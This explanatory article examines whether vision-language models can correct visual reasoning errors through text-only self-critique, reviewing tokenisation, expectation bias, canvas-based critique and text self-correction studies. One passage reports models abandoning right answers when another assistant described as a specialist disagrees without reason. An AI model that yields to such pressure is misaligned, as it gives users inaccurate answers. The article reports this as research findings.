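# Can text-only reasoning correct itself on visual tasks?

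## How a vision-language model sees, reasons and revises

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to read charts and documents, describe photographs, solve geometry problems from a diagram and operate software from screenshots. Current examples include Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Most can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users and developers often ask them to criticise what they have written and then revise it.

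The benefit of text-only self-correction is disputed for questions about pictures. A critic that works only in text may catch an arithmetic slip or a case that the reasoning skipped. It is less clear how it could catch a chair that the model failed to count, since the model gets no new picture, measurement or correct answer between its first and second attempts. Some argue that revision in text must therefore fail on visual tasks. Whether they are right depends on what information the model has available when it revises, which in turn depends on how a picture gets into a language model.

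### From picture to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A picture has to take the same form. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual design. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder also passes information between patches, so each list reflects the patch's surroundings too. A small network called the connector then converts the lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted lists, called image tokens, join the question's tokens in the context, which is everything the language model can read when it produces its next word.

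The number of image tokens depends on the size of the picture. In Qwen3-VL a patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, and the connector merges each block of two by two patches into one token, so that a token covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of height H and width W therefore yields

N = (H × W) / (32 × 32)

tokens. For an image of 896 by 896 pixels that makes 784, as *VTCBench* (2025) works out. Gemma 4 also starts from 16-pixel patches but pools them three by three, and it first resizes the image to fit a limit on tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, gives a miniature example with a limit of ten: the software resizes the picture to a grid of two by four blocks, the encoder processes 72 patches, and the language model receives 8 tokens. The real limits run from 70 to 1,120. One member of the family, with 12 billion parameters, has no separate encoder and projects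 blocks of raw pixels straight into the language model.

Small patches keep finer detail but lengthen the sequence, which requires more computation. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) compares this trade-off to choosing a vocabulary of pixels. When the token limit falls from 1,120 to 280, the largest Gemma 4 model's score on InfographicVQA, a test with densely printed graphics, drops from 92.0 to 82.8, and the 12-billion-parameter model's score drops from 88.4 to 58.7. On MATH-Vision, which consists of mathematics problems with figures, the largest model loses only about two points.

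*ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, probed the encoder of Qwen3.8 to examine what happens to detail inside a token. For patterns that repeat more often than about every 42 pixels, a simple decoder could recover less than half of the variation from the finished tokens. A second experiment placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier reading the image tokens directly got the count right every time. The language model was right in at least 93% of cases when there were fewer shapes than tokens, in 27% when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes than tokens. So a wrong answer about a picture can occur either because the detail did not survive encoding or because the language model did not use detail that is present in the image tokens. Only the second kind of error leaves the detail in the context for a revision to find.

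### Writing one token at a time

The language model produces its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the context and starts again. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey, write the step as

x_t ~ P( · | x_<t, v, Q; Θ)

Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is all the text written so far, v is the set of image features, Q is the question and Θ is the model's trained weights. The encoder computes v once, at the start, and v stays the same as the text grows. The model can still draw on the image tokens for each new token and give weight to different ones.

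The model outputs only text. It is trained to predict the next text token, and the training loss described in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) excludes image tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this objective does not directly reward the model for preserving what the image tokens originally encoded.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. It works because the loop just described turns each written sum or intermediate conclusion into input for every later step, which gives the model more computation and a place to keep partial results. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) cautions that the written steps may be wrong, may not reflect what produced the answer, and may go unused in later steps.

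Written reasoning helps more on some visual tasks than on others. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in a "thinking" variant, trained to write long chains of thought, and an ordinary one. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the largest thinking model scores 74.6 on MATH-Vision, against 66.5 for its ordinary counterpart. On CountBench, a counting test, the thinking model scores 93.7 and the ordinary one 93.0, and on a set of elementary questions about lines and shapes the thinking model scores slightly lower. These results loosely suggest that written steps help deduction more than perception, though the two variants also differ in training, which may explain some of the differences.

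When revising its reasoning, the model can add to the text in its context but cannot change what is already there. If a chain of thought contains the words "five chairs" and the model later writes "no, six", both statements remain, and every later token is conditioned on both. *Canvas-of-Thought* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an append-only stream, in which the model can fix even one misplaced coordinate in a geometry problem only by writing a correction further down or generating the whole passage again.

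Some systems can delete earlier reasoning, but they need added mechanisms to do it. *PENCIL* (2025) adds a rule that deletes intermediate steps once they have produced their result. In *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model periodically identifies passages that are no longer useful, and a separate program removes them. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six sets of hard text problems, mostly mathematics, from 44.2% to 48.1%. Such deletion removes clutter but adds no new information about a picture.

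### One round of self-critique

Suppose we ask a vision-language model to count the chairs in a photograph of a dining table. There are six, but one is almost entirely hidden behind the table. The model writes that it finds two chairs along each side and one at the near end, which makes five.

The second instruction is to look for errors in that answer. The critic is whatever carries out this instruction, usually the same model with a different prompt. Suppose the critic writes that the answer does not account for the far end of the table. The third instruction is to revise the answer, and the model, with the critique in its context, writes "six".

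The correction is right, but the text doesn't show where it came from. The critic may have used the image tokens, which encode the top of a chair back visible above the table. It may equally have relied on its weights, since dining tables usually have chairs at both ends. If the photograph had shown only five chairs, relying on the weights would have produced the same critique, word for word, and turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

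| Step | Weights | Question | Earlier text | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | yes | yes | only the model's own reasoning so far | yes |
| Critique | yes | yes | the answer and its reasoning | only if the image is in view |
| Revision | yes | yes | the answer and the critique | only if the image is in view |

The whole procedure is text-only revision, meaning that the critique and rewriting happen in text and the model receives no new image, tool result or label. It has two forms. In revision with the image in view, the photograph stays in the context throughout. In revision without the image, the critic gets the question and the earlier text but not the photograph. It can still check whether "two along each side and one at the end" adds up to five and whether the reasoning skipped a place, but it has to rely on its weights for everything else. Outside help, such as a label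 or a tool's output, would make the correction externally aided instead of intrinsic. One kind of outside help is a rendered state, a drawing of the model's own hypothesis that the model receives as a picture.

### When expectation overrides the picture

A model's parametric knowledge is what it stored in its weights during training, as opposed to what it gets from its input. An example is the fact that dogs have four legs. Such knowledge is useful for nearly every photograph, which also makes it hard to detect, because a model that answers "four" may have counted the legs or merely recognised a dog.

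Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things so that the correct answers contradicted common knowledge. They gave pumas a fifth leg and the three-striped Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other subjects. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and about three quarters of their answers matched common knowledge. Accuracy on animal legs was 2%, although a simple classifier could read the leg count from the output of vision encoders with 95% accuracy. Removing the background, which gave some of the cues to what the subject was, raised overall accuracy to 38%. Asking the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image made only a marginal difference.

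Newer models do better but still show the effect. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of pictures, each pair differing in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most counts small to limit errors caused by difficulty with counting itself. Across 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Human accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave exactly the normal count, whereas weak counting alone would have produced more varied wrong answers. Missing parts misled the models more than extra parts did.

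The image seems to trigger the errors, since accuracy hardly changed when the question said "animal" instead of "parrot". The models also gave less attention to the ears or legs they were asked about when they answered wrongly. Artificially strengthening that attention raised accuracy by about three points, which suggests that the image tokens contained some evidence the models underused, though most of the gap remains unexplained.

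Some of what looks like parametric knowledge may be coarse vision, with expectation filling in what the image tokens leave unclear. *ResVision* tested a model on one of the altered photographs from Vo and colleagues, a shoe with four stripes, and the model gave the expected answer, "three". At that size the stripes lay across two image tokens. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the same model answered "four". Vo and colleagues had also varied image size and found little effect, but their largest images measured 1,152 pixels on the longer side, the size at which the model in *ResVision* still miscounted.

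### Prompting, voting and training

One way developers can change how a model answers is prompting, which alters only the instructions. When Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some pictures had unrealistic counts and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy on altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. Letting four of the models write a chain of thought before answering brought a similar gain of just under four points.

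Majority voting means sampling several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and keeping the most frequent one. It removes errors that vary from one sample to the next, but if most samples say that the five-legged puma has four legs, the final answer will still be four.

The other two methods change the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples. Qwen3-VL was trained on about 1.2 million of them, and those for the thinking variant included written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training makes the text that led to them more probable. For the reasoning part of this stage, Alibaba's team used about 30,000 questions whose answers a rule or a program could check, and dropped those the model already solved more than 90% of the time.

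Reinforcement learning can also counter parametric knowledge directly. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a later stage designed to unlearn strong but false expectations, using tasks such as counting objects when there are more or fewer than usual. These expectations have nevertheless persisted. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model in the series and one of the two best open models in *CounterCount*, was right on 62.1% of the altered pictures.

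## The argument that text-only revision has nothing to check against

Sun and colleagues claim that text-only revision must fail on visual tasks, and they use this claim to explain the weakness of the methods they compared with their own. In their system, the model sets out its current understanding of a problem on a web page, a browser turns the page into a picture, and a critic compares that picture with the original image. They describe the other methods as reasoning mainly in text and lacking a "renderable external substrate", meaning a record outside the running text that software can turn into a picture. They conclude that these methods are "structurally incapable" of a visually grounded critique and can correct themselves using only the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

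The first half of that conclusion is true almost by definition, since a method that draws nothing has no drawing to compare with anything. The second half, about parametric knowledge, is a substantive claim, and it looks too broad because one of the rival methods lets the model call external tools.

### A wrong assumption about sliding

Sun and colleagues illustrate the claim with a mechanics problem about a sliding body. A rigid body moving in a plane usually turns at each instant about a single point, called the instantaneous centre of rotation (I). Every point of the body moves at right angles to the line that joins it to I. To find I, a solver takes two points whose directions of motion are known and draws a line through each at right angles to that point's motion. I is where the two lines cross.

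In the text-only solution, the model implicitly assumes that the sliding is horizontal. This puts point I in the wrong place, and the model derives IB = R√3 for its distance from point B, where R is a length in the problem. Nothing in the algebra that follows reveals the error. When the model draws the same set-up, the critic reports a spatial conflict. The model then rotates the arrow that represents the motion, and the distance becomes IB = R.

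An arrangement simpler than the original problem produces the same two values. Let A and B be two points of the body a distance R apart, and let the line from A to I make an angle of 60° with AB. If the line from B to I also makes an angle of 60° with AB, the triangle is equilateral and IB = R. If the solver gets B's direction of motion wrong by 30°, so that the line from B makes a right angle with AB, then IB = R tan 60° = R√3.

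Both versions describe possible motions of a rigid body. A critic who read only the second derivation would find no contradiction in it, and an accurate drawing of it would also look sound. To find the mistake, the critic has to compare the assumed direction with the one given in the problem.

### The argument in four steps

Sun and colleagues do not set their reasoning out formally, but it comes to this:

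1. A check on a claim needs something other than the claim itself.
2. In text-only revision, the model has only its weights and the earlier text.
3. Text hides spatial contradictions that a picture exposes.
4. The model can read the picture and act on what it finds.

Therefore, without a rendered state, the model cannot correct visual errors.

The claim that text-only reasoning cannot correct itself on visual tasks depends on the first two statements. The other two explain why a drawing would help, but they don't show that one is necessary.

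People who make this argument might also believe something weaker than "cannot." On the strictest reading, correction is impossible. One successful correction would not refute that, because a model that changes its answers at random will sometimes be right. Better evidence would be a model that, all else equal, corrects visual errors more often with the image than without it.

Most related work fits a more modest conclusion, that correction is possible but unreliable. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing methods for revising answers in text without re-examining the visual evidence. This describes what models do now and leaves open whether they could correct themselves through text alone. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), fewer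 than 1% of the answers sampled during reinforcement learning went from wrong to right, even when the prompt encouraged self-correction. Changes from right to wrong were also rare, because the models mostly kept their first answer. The low rate is good evidence that correction is unreliable, but models that seldom change their answers barely test whether it is possible.

The weakest conclusion is that a rendered state merely helps, and perhaps only on some tasks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend a position of this kind, the visual superiority hypothesis, in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*. Using a model that can generate both text and images, they compared reasoning in words alone with reasoning that alternates between words and generated pictures. The pictures brought large gains on tasks where words describe the situation poorly or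 where the model lacks the relevant knowledge in verbal form. They gave no clear advantage in mazes or in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, where a few coordinates describe the whole situation. The experiments tested reasoning in general, not the correction of wrong answers, but they make it unlikely that pictures are equally important for every visual task.

### Three meanings of "text-only"

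The statement that the model has only its weights and the earlier text is true or false depending on what "text-only" means.

It may mean that the critic gets no image at all, in which case the statement is true.

Text-only reasoning may mean that a model reads the image once and writes a description, which then replaces the image. Su and colleagues describe two early systems that work this way. In Socratic Models, a vision-language model passes a description of the image to a text-only language model. PromptCap improves on this by tailoring its captions to the question. The text is then more useful, but a critic checking the reasoning still has only that text and its own weights. It can notice that the reasoning counts five chairs where the description lists six, but it cannot recover a chair that the description left out.

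Finally, "text-only" may mean that the model writes only text while the image remains available throughout, as is usual for vision-language models. The image features then help determine every token, including those in a critique and a revision, as the formula in the previous section shows. The model has these features as well as its weights and the earlier text, so the statement is false as it stands.

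| What "text-only" means | What the critic has besides its weights and the question | Only weights and text? |
|---|---|---|
| No image at all | the earlier answer and reasoning | yes |
| Image replaced by a description | the earlier answer and reasoning, and the description | yes |
| Image in view | the earlier answer and reasoning, and the image features | no |

Someone who accepts the formula could still object that the features are present but the model stops using them once it begins to write. This objection would be right if the revised answer stayed the same whatever picture was in the context.

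### Do models use the image while they write?

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting off a model's access to the image tokens partway through. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to count the objects of a given colour in artificial scenes of six or seven objects. When it answered directly, a cut made after it had processed the question did not reduce its accuracy. When it reasoned step by step, the same cut did. A cut after 32 tokens of reasoning reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as one at the start, and a cut after 64 tokens had little effect. So the model was using the image features as it wrote, at least early in its reasoning.

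The dependence disappeared when the prompt listed every object with its colour, but not when it listed the objects without their colours. A model that has the image can therefore end up working from text once the facts it needs are written down. In revision, the critique comes after the model has described the image. If that description is false, a critic that works from it will repeat the error even though the image is still in the context.

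Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, created this conflict between text and picture using 800 pairs of images that look nearly alike but require different answers to the same question. The model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then swapped in the other and continued the model's text with a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again". The largest model they tested, the thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-235B, was right 34.1% of the time after the swap, compared with 88.8% when it saw the second image with no earlier reasoning. When the request to look again came from the user in a new turn, accuracy was 85.4%. The new image, question and earlier reasoning were the same for both reminders, so the model had the information it needed each time but used it far less when the reminder was part of its own text.

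Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same pairs in *Recompute or Reuse?* to compare revision with and without the image. For each of 16 models, they kept only the pairs where the model answered correctly when shown each image separately. They then gave the model its reasoning about the old image and asked it to reflect, with either the new image or no image. The table shows how often three of the models gave the correct answer for the new image and how often they repeated the old answer.

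| Model | New answer, no image | New answer, image in view | Old answer, no image | Old answer, image in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 0.6% | 22.6% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | 1.1% | 56.9% | 97.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.1% | 88.0% | 92.7% | 4.4% |

The low figures without the image were expected, because nothing in the text indicated that the picture had changed. The weights and the earlier text were the same in both conditions, so they could not have caused the large increases when the image was in view. These increases are direct evidence against the claim that text-only revision, in the ordinary sense, can draw only on the weights and the earlier text.

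They are also evidence of unreliability. Every model in the table could answer all of these questions without the old reasoning, so the shortfall from 100% measures the harm that reasoning did. The shortfall was 12 points for Gemma and 77 for Qwen, which usually gave neither the old answer nor the new one. Fan and colleagues traced much of the harm to sentences that described the old picture or drew conclusions from it. Across the 16 models, deleting those sentences raised the share of correct answers by about 44 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the stated final answer changed the models' preferences very little on average.

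Both experiments concern errors that a model could avoid by reading the current picture afresh. An error the model made itself may be harder to correct. If it counted five chairs when there were six, its second reading starts from the same image features that led to the first count.

### What makes a check independent?

A check needs something other than the claim itself, but this requirement is easily met. A model's weights hold a great deal of knowledge, and one part of it can expose a mistake in another. If a model writes that the angles of a triangle are 70°, 60° and 60°, it can detect an error by using the fact that they must add up to 180°, although this fact doesn't show which angle to change.

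The argument therefore needs a stricter requirement, that the check come from outside the model. This is false for calculation errors and contradictions, which a model can find from the text alone. It is more plausible for a misreading, such as counting five chairs when there are six, because the error may be consistent with everything else in the text. Evidence against it would be a critic that corrects misreadings without the image more often than knowledge of typical scenes would allow. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, models without an image reached the right answer in at most 3.5% of cases where the old reasoning was coherent.

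A drawing is not obviously independent either, because the model draws what it already takes to be the case. Another example from Sun and colleagues asks how many triangles there are in a figure where lines run from the top corner of a large triangle to its base. The model drew two inner lines and counted six triangles. The critic compared the drawing with the original and found that there should be three inner lines. These give five points on the base, counting the corners, and any two of them form a triangle with the top corner, so the right answer is

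C(5, 2) = (5 × 4) / 2 = 10.

The critic found the error because it had the original figure as well as the first drawing, which had nothing wrong with it as a drawing. In text-only revision with the image in view, a critic also has the original figure and could compare the words "two inner lines" with it directly. Comparing two pictures may well be easier than comparing a picture with a sentence, but that would show that drawing helps, not that correction is impossible without it.

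### What a picture can expose

The case for drawing is stronger when parts of a hypothesis conflict with one another. Sun and colleagues give the example of solid objects that overlap when they should not. A model can write down positions and sizes without working out that two of the objects would occupy the same space. Once a program has drawn them, the overlap is easy to see, even without the original image.

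Even so, a program can detect the overlap without a picture by calculating from the coordinates whether the distance between the balls' centres is less than the sum of their radii. *Draw2Think* uses this kind of check for geometry. The model builds its figure in GeoGebra, which enforces geometric relations exactly, and receives measurements in return. *Draw2Think* criticizes methods based on rendered pixels because they don't guarantee that the figure satisfies the stated relations exactly. If measurements catch the same errors as drawings, then text-only revision in these cases lacks an external state to check against, but that state need not be rendered.

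Drawings can also add mistakes. In one problem from Sun and colleagues, angle A of a triangle ABC is 27°, and the task is to find the angle between two lines that bisect other angles of the figure. The model's text correctly extended the side BC, but its drawing extended AC. The critic noticed the mismatch, and the model repaired the drawing. The method in the text was already correct and gave the answer, half of 27°, or 13.5°. A few such cases do not settle how often a drawing would expose a contradiction that goes unnoticed in text. Testing this requires critics with and without drawings to look for the same errors. If the critics without drawings found as many, the claim would fail.

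Su and colleagues go further than the canvas argument in what they expect from pictures. They contrast "thinking about images", where the model encodes an image once and reasons in text, with "thinking with images", where any step of the reasoning can be a picture. In their notation each new step is

z_t ~ P( · | S_t, I, Q; Θ)

where S_t is the history of earlier steps, I is now the input image, Q and Θ are again the question and the weights, and z_t may be either text or an image. That image can be a crop of the original, a diagram made by a program or a scene that the model generates itself. They imagine a robot arm that has to pick up an apple without knocking over a glass. The model generates a picture of the planned movement, sees the gripper hit the glass, and changes the plan. They call this perceptual self-critique, and they hold that it hands the job of validation to "the coherence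 of the physical world itself".

A generated picture can repeat the error it is supposed to reveal. If the model wrongly predicts that the arm will clear the glass, it may generate a picture showing exactly that. A physics simulation would be a better test, because its rules do not depend on the model's predictions. Su and colleagues themselves warn that a flawed image can do more damage than a flawed sentence. In their example, a model trying to identify what a product is made of zooms in on the wooden table beneath it and then gives a sensible analysis of the wood.

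The last step of the argument is that the model can read the returned picture and act on it. This step would fail if revisions were no better with the right picture than with a blank or unrelated one. There is some reason to doubt it, because according to *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that learned self-reflection through longer text reasoning often rely too much on the text of the prompt and fail to use visual feedback. The argument also assumes that a model that misread the original image can read a drawing and compare it with that image. This is possible, since a clean drawing may be easier to read than a photograph and may direct the critic to the right detail, but it is not certain.

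### The "reasoning after perception" position

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* that the fault lies earlier, in the encoding of the image. The encoder finishes before the reasoning begins, so it cannot look for the details the reasoning will need. They say that encoders trained to match images with text keep what is easy to put into words, such as which objects are present, and lose details, such as whether two lines cross, that more reasoning in text cannot recover.

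They express this as an inequality. Let z* be a representation that keeps exactly the visual information a task requires, and let z̃ be the visual information that one could recover from what the language model receives. Then

‖z* − z̃‖ ≤ ε_enc + ε_proj

where ε_enc is the gap left by the encoder and ε_proj is the loss in converting its output for the language model. The inequality limits how large the gap can be and does not show that the model must make mistakes. For that, Gao and colleagues add that images with the same general content but different geometry collapse together in the conversion. If two images that need different answers become identical, no model can answer both correctly.

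That conclusion is sound if the representations are identical. But the mathematical condition is only that they end up much closer together than before, so they can still be distinct. Only an experiment can show whether a particular detail is lost. In the *ResVision* test with rows of small shapes, the detail survived even where the language model always miscounted.

For their own experiment, Gao and colleagues made 490 images that are easy to check by eye but hard to describe, including words hidden in scenes, distorted three-dimensional letters, colour-blindness plates and merged Chinese characters. Fifteen models, most of them from 2025, scored at or near zero, and allowing 32 attempts per image hardly helped. The researchers then retrained parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the four kinds of image. Retraining only the vision encoder raised accuracy from zero to between 87% and 94%, while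 retraining only the language part left it below 1%. The improvement did not carry over to tasks in other visual styles, but for these images and this model, the encoder was clearly the obstacle. The experiment did not include critique and revision, but revision in text would have had to work from the same deficient features.

Gao and colleagues do not accept tools as a solution either. A model can crop an image or write code that plots one, but in their view it still does the critical reasoning steps in text. The same objection would apply to the canvas that Sun and colleagues offer as a remedy, because the model writes code for the drawing and then receives the result through its ordinary encoder, which Gao and colleagues would see as the same bottleneck.

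One of Gao and colleagues' own results counts against that objection. Accuracy went up when they shrank the images that contained hidden words. They take this as a sign that models rely on coarse content instead of fine structure. But it also means that a tool that returned a smaller copy could give the model information it had not obtained from the original, even if the model then reasoned only in text.

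Their position is also narrower than the subtitle suggests. They allow that text is adequate for captions and for questions about what a scene contains, and limit their claim to tasks that need fine spatial detail, such as geometry, exact counting and judging which object hides another. They also acknowledge that attention to image tokens retrieves information from the image. A model that revises its answer with the image in context can therefore consult the image, but only as the encoder has represented it.

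## What counts as self-correction, and what text tasks show about it

When a model revises its answer to a word problem or a logic puzzle, the critic can reread the entire question, so a missing image cannot explain a failed correction. Experiments on text tasks therefore show how much of the difficulty with revision exists without images. Comparing these experiments requires care because researchers use "self-correction" for procedures that give the model very different amounts of help.

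### What makes a correction intrinsic

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as revision that relies only on the model's own abilities, without outside feedback. Its procedure has the same three steps as the chair example: answer, critique and revision.

Suppose a model solving a word problem writes that 7 × 18 is 116. In intrinsic self-correction, it has to catch the mistake by rereading its work. With a tool, a calculator gives it the correct product, 126. With human feedback, a person might write that the multiplication looks wrong. With a label, a program compares the final answer with the answer key, and the model tries again only if they differ. In sampling again, the model solves the problem from scratch without seeing its first attempt, so it revises nothing. A majority vote may then choose among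 the answers.

The use of labels is easy to overlook because they need not appear in any prompt. If a program stops the procedure once the answer is right, the model gets no information about the problem, but it also can't change a right answer to a wrong one. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, presents a method as intrinsic, but an evaluator checks each answer against the true one and sends only failed attempts on to reflection.

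Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call a test of self-correction fair only if the first answer is the best the model can produce with the information available during correction. Huang and colleagues give an example from a writing task with set constraints on the text. With an earlier study's prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it.

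Kamoi and colleagues applied these standards to work published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces successful self-correction on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check one at a time.

### When revision raises accuracy

Correcting an answer can involve detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. A model may do one of these without another. For example, it can detect an error in the earlier triangle, whose angles add up to 190°, without locating it. It can also repair an answer without locating the error, by solving the problem again from the start.

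A critic may also raise false alarms about right answers. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, one round of revision changes accuracy by

(1 − a)·d·r − a·f·b

where d is the share of wrong answers in which the critic detects an error, r is the share of those that the model repairs, f is the share of right answers that the critic wrongly doubts, and b is the share of those that revision spoils. Locating the error is part of r. The first product counts answers that go from wrong to right, and the second counts answers that go from right to wrong.

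Suppose a critic detects half of all wrong answers (d = 0.5) and the model corrects 40% of those (r = 0.4). The critic also flags 15% of right answers (f = 0.15), and the model changes every one of those to a wrong answer (b = 1). Revision then corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 15% of right ones.

| Accuracy before revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
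| 30% | 14 points | 4.5 points | +9.5 points |
| 60% | 8 points | 9 points | −1 point |
| 90% | 2 points | 13.5 points | −11.5 points |

With these rates, revision helps only when initial accuracy is below about 57%. Tang and Lin (2026) state the general rule for yes-or-no questions in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. If initial accuracy is a, revision helps only when the model reverses wrong answers at more than a/(1 − a) times the rate at which it reverses right ones. At 90% accuracy, that threshold is nine times, because the model starts with nine right answers for every wrong one.

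In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B first answered 2,921 of 3,270 questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Revision corrected 122 of its wrong answers (35%) but made 159 of its right answers wrong (5.4%), so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

A better model can therefore lose more by revising, even if its critic is just as good. Its remaining errors may also be harder to detect and repair, which would lower d and r. But it may doubt fewer right answers, and a low enough f would outweigh both effects. Tang and Lin found one such case when they had another assistant disagree with a model's answer without giving a reason. This test is not strictly intrinsic, although the disagreement added no new facts about the question. When they described the other assistant as a specialist, all five models in their main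 test lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy. In a smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to pass its threshold, and its accuracy did not fall.

More rounds do not remove the problem. *Confidence v.s. Critique*, a 2024 study, had already split accuracy after revision into the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same split to repeated rounds. If the two chances stay fixed for a given question, the probability of a right answer approaches

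(d·r) / (d·r + f·b)

in the notation used here. For the critic in the example this is 0.2/0.35, or 57%, which is also the accuracy at which one round neither helps nor hurts. If the rates were the same for every question, a model that started at 90% would fall to 78.5% after one round and drift towards 57% with further ones.

### The 2023 result and a reply to it

Earlier in 2023, several studies had reported that models improved their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the correct-answer labels that some of those studies used. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, then revised their answers up to twice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

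| Model and test | First answer | Revised with labels | Revised without labels, one round | Revised without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

With labels, accuracy could not fall, because the program stopped as soon as an answer was right. This set f to zero and removed the second product from the formula. On a multiple-choice test, labels also let the model eliminate wrong options. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, two rounds would have added about 12 points, compared with the reported gain of 13.9.

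Without labels, all these scores fell. GPT-4's score fell more than GPT-3.5's on GSM8K, where more of its first answers were right and could be changed to wrong ones, but far less on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look somewhat relevant, so a request for review can push a model from the right option to another. GPT-4 kept its first answers more often than GPT-3.5 did.

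They also compared revision with repeated sampling, using the same number of responses for each. Several copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems by criticising one another's answers. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the prompts had caused the losses, because an instruction to "find problems" suggests that there are some. They compared this instruction with a neutral request to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer, and set the temperature, which controls randomness in choosing tokens, to zero. Across six sets of questions, GPT-4 averaged 89.1% before revision, 80.5% after the request to find problems and 89.7% after the neutral one. The neutral prompts raised the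 averages of all four main models by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

In the formula, the wording seems to affect mainly f. Temperature probably explains less of the disagreement, since Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature and found losses. Liu and colleagues refute the broad claim that intrinsic self-correction cannot help, but the average gain was about one point and took two extra calls to the model. Some of that gain may also come from ordinary reasoning that the model did after its first answer instead of before it. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without writing out its reasoning, revision could raise its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same accuracy it reached when it reasoned before its first answer.

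### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, attributed failures of self-correction to difficulty finding errors. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, most with a mistake somewhere. In one solution, one of four words went missing halfway through the sorting. They asked models to identify the first wrong step, if there was one. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best model tested, answered correctly for only 52.9% of the solutions. When told where the mistake was, models corrected many wrong answers and made few right answers wrong.

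When the models had to reason about each step separately, they were more likely to find fault with solutions that contained no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Raising d in this way may therefore also raise f.

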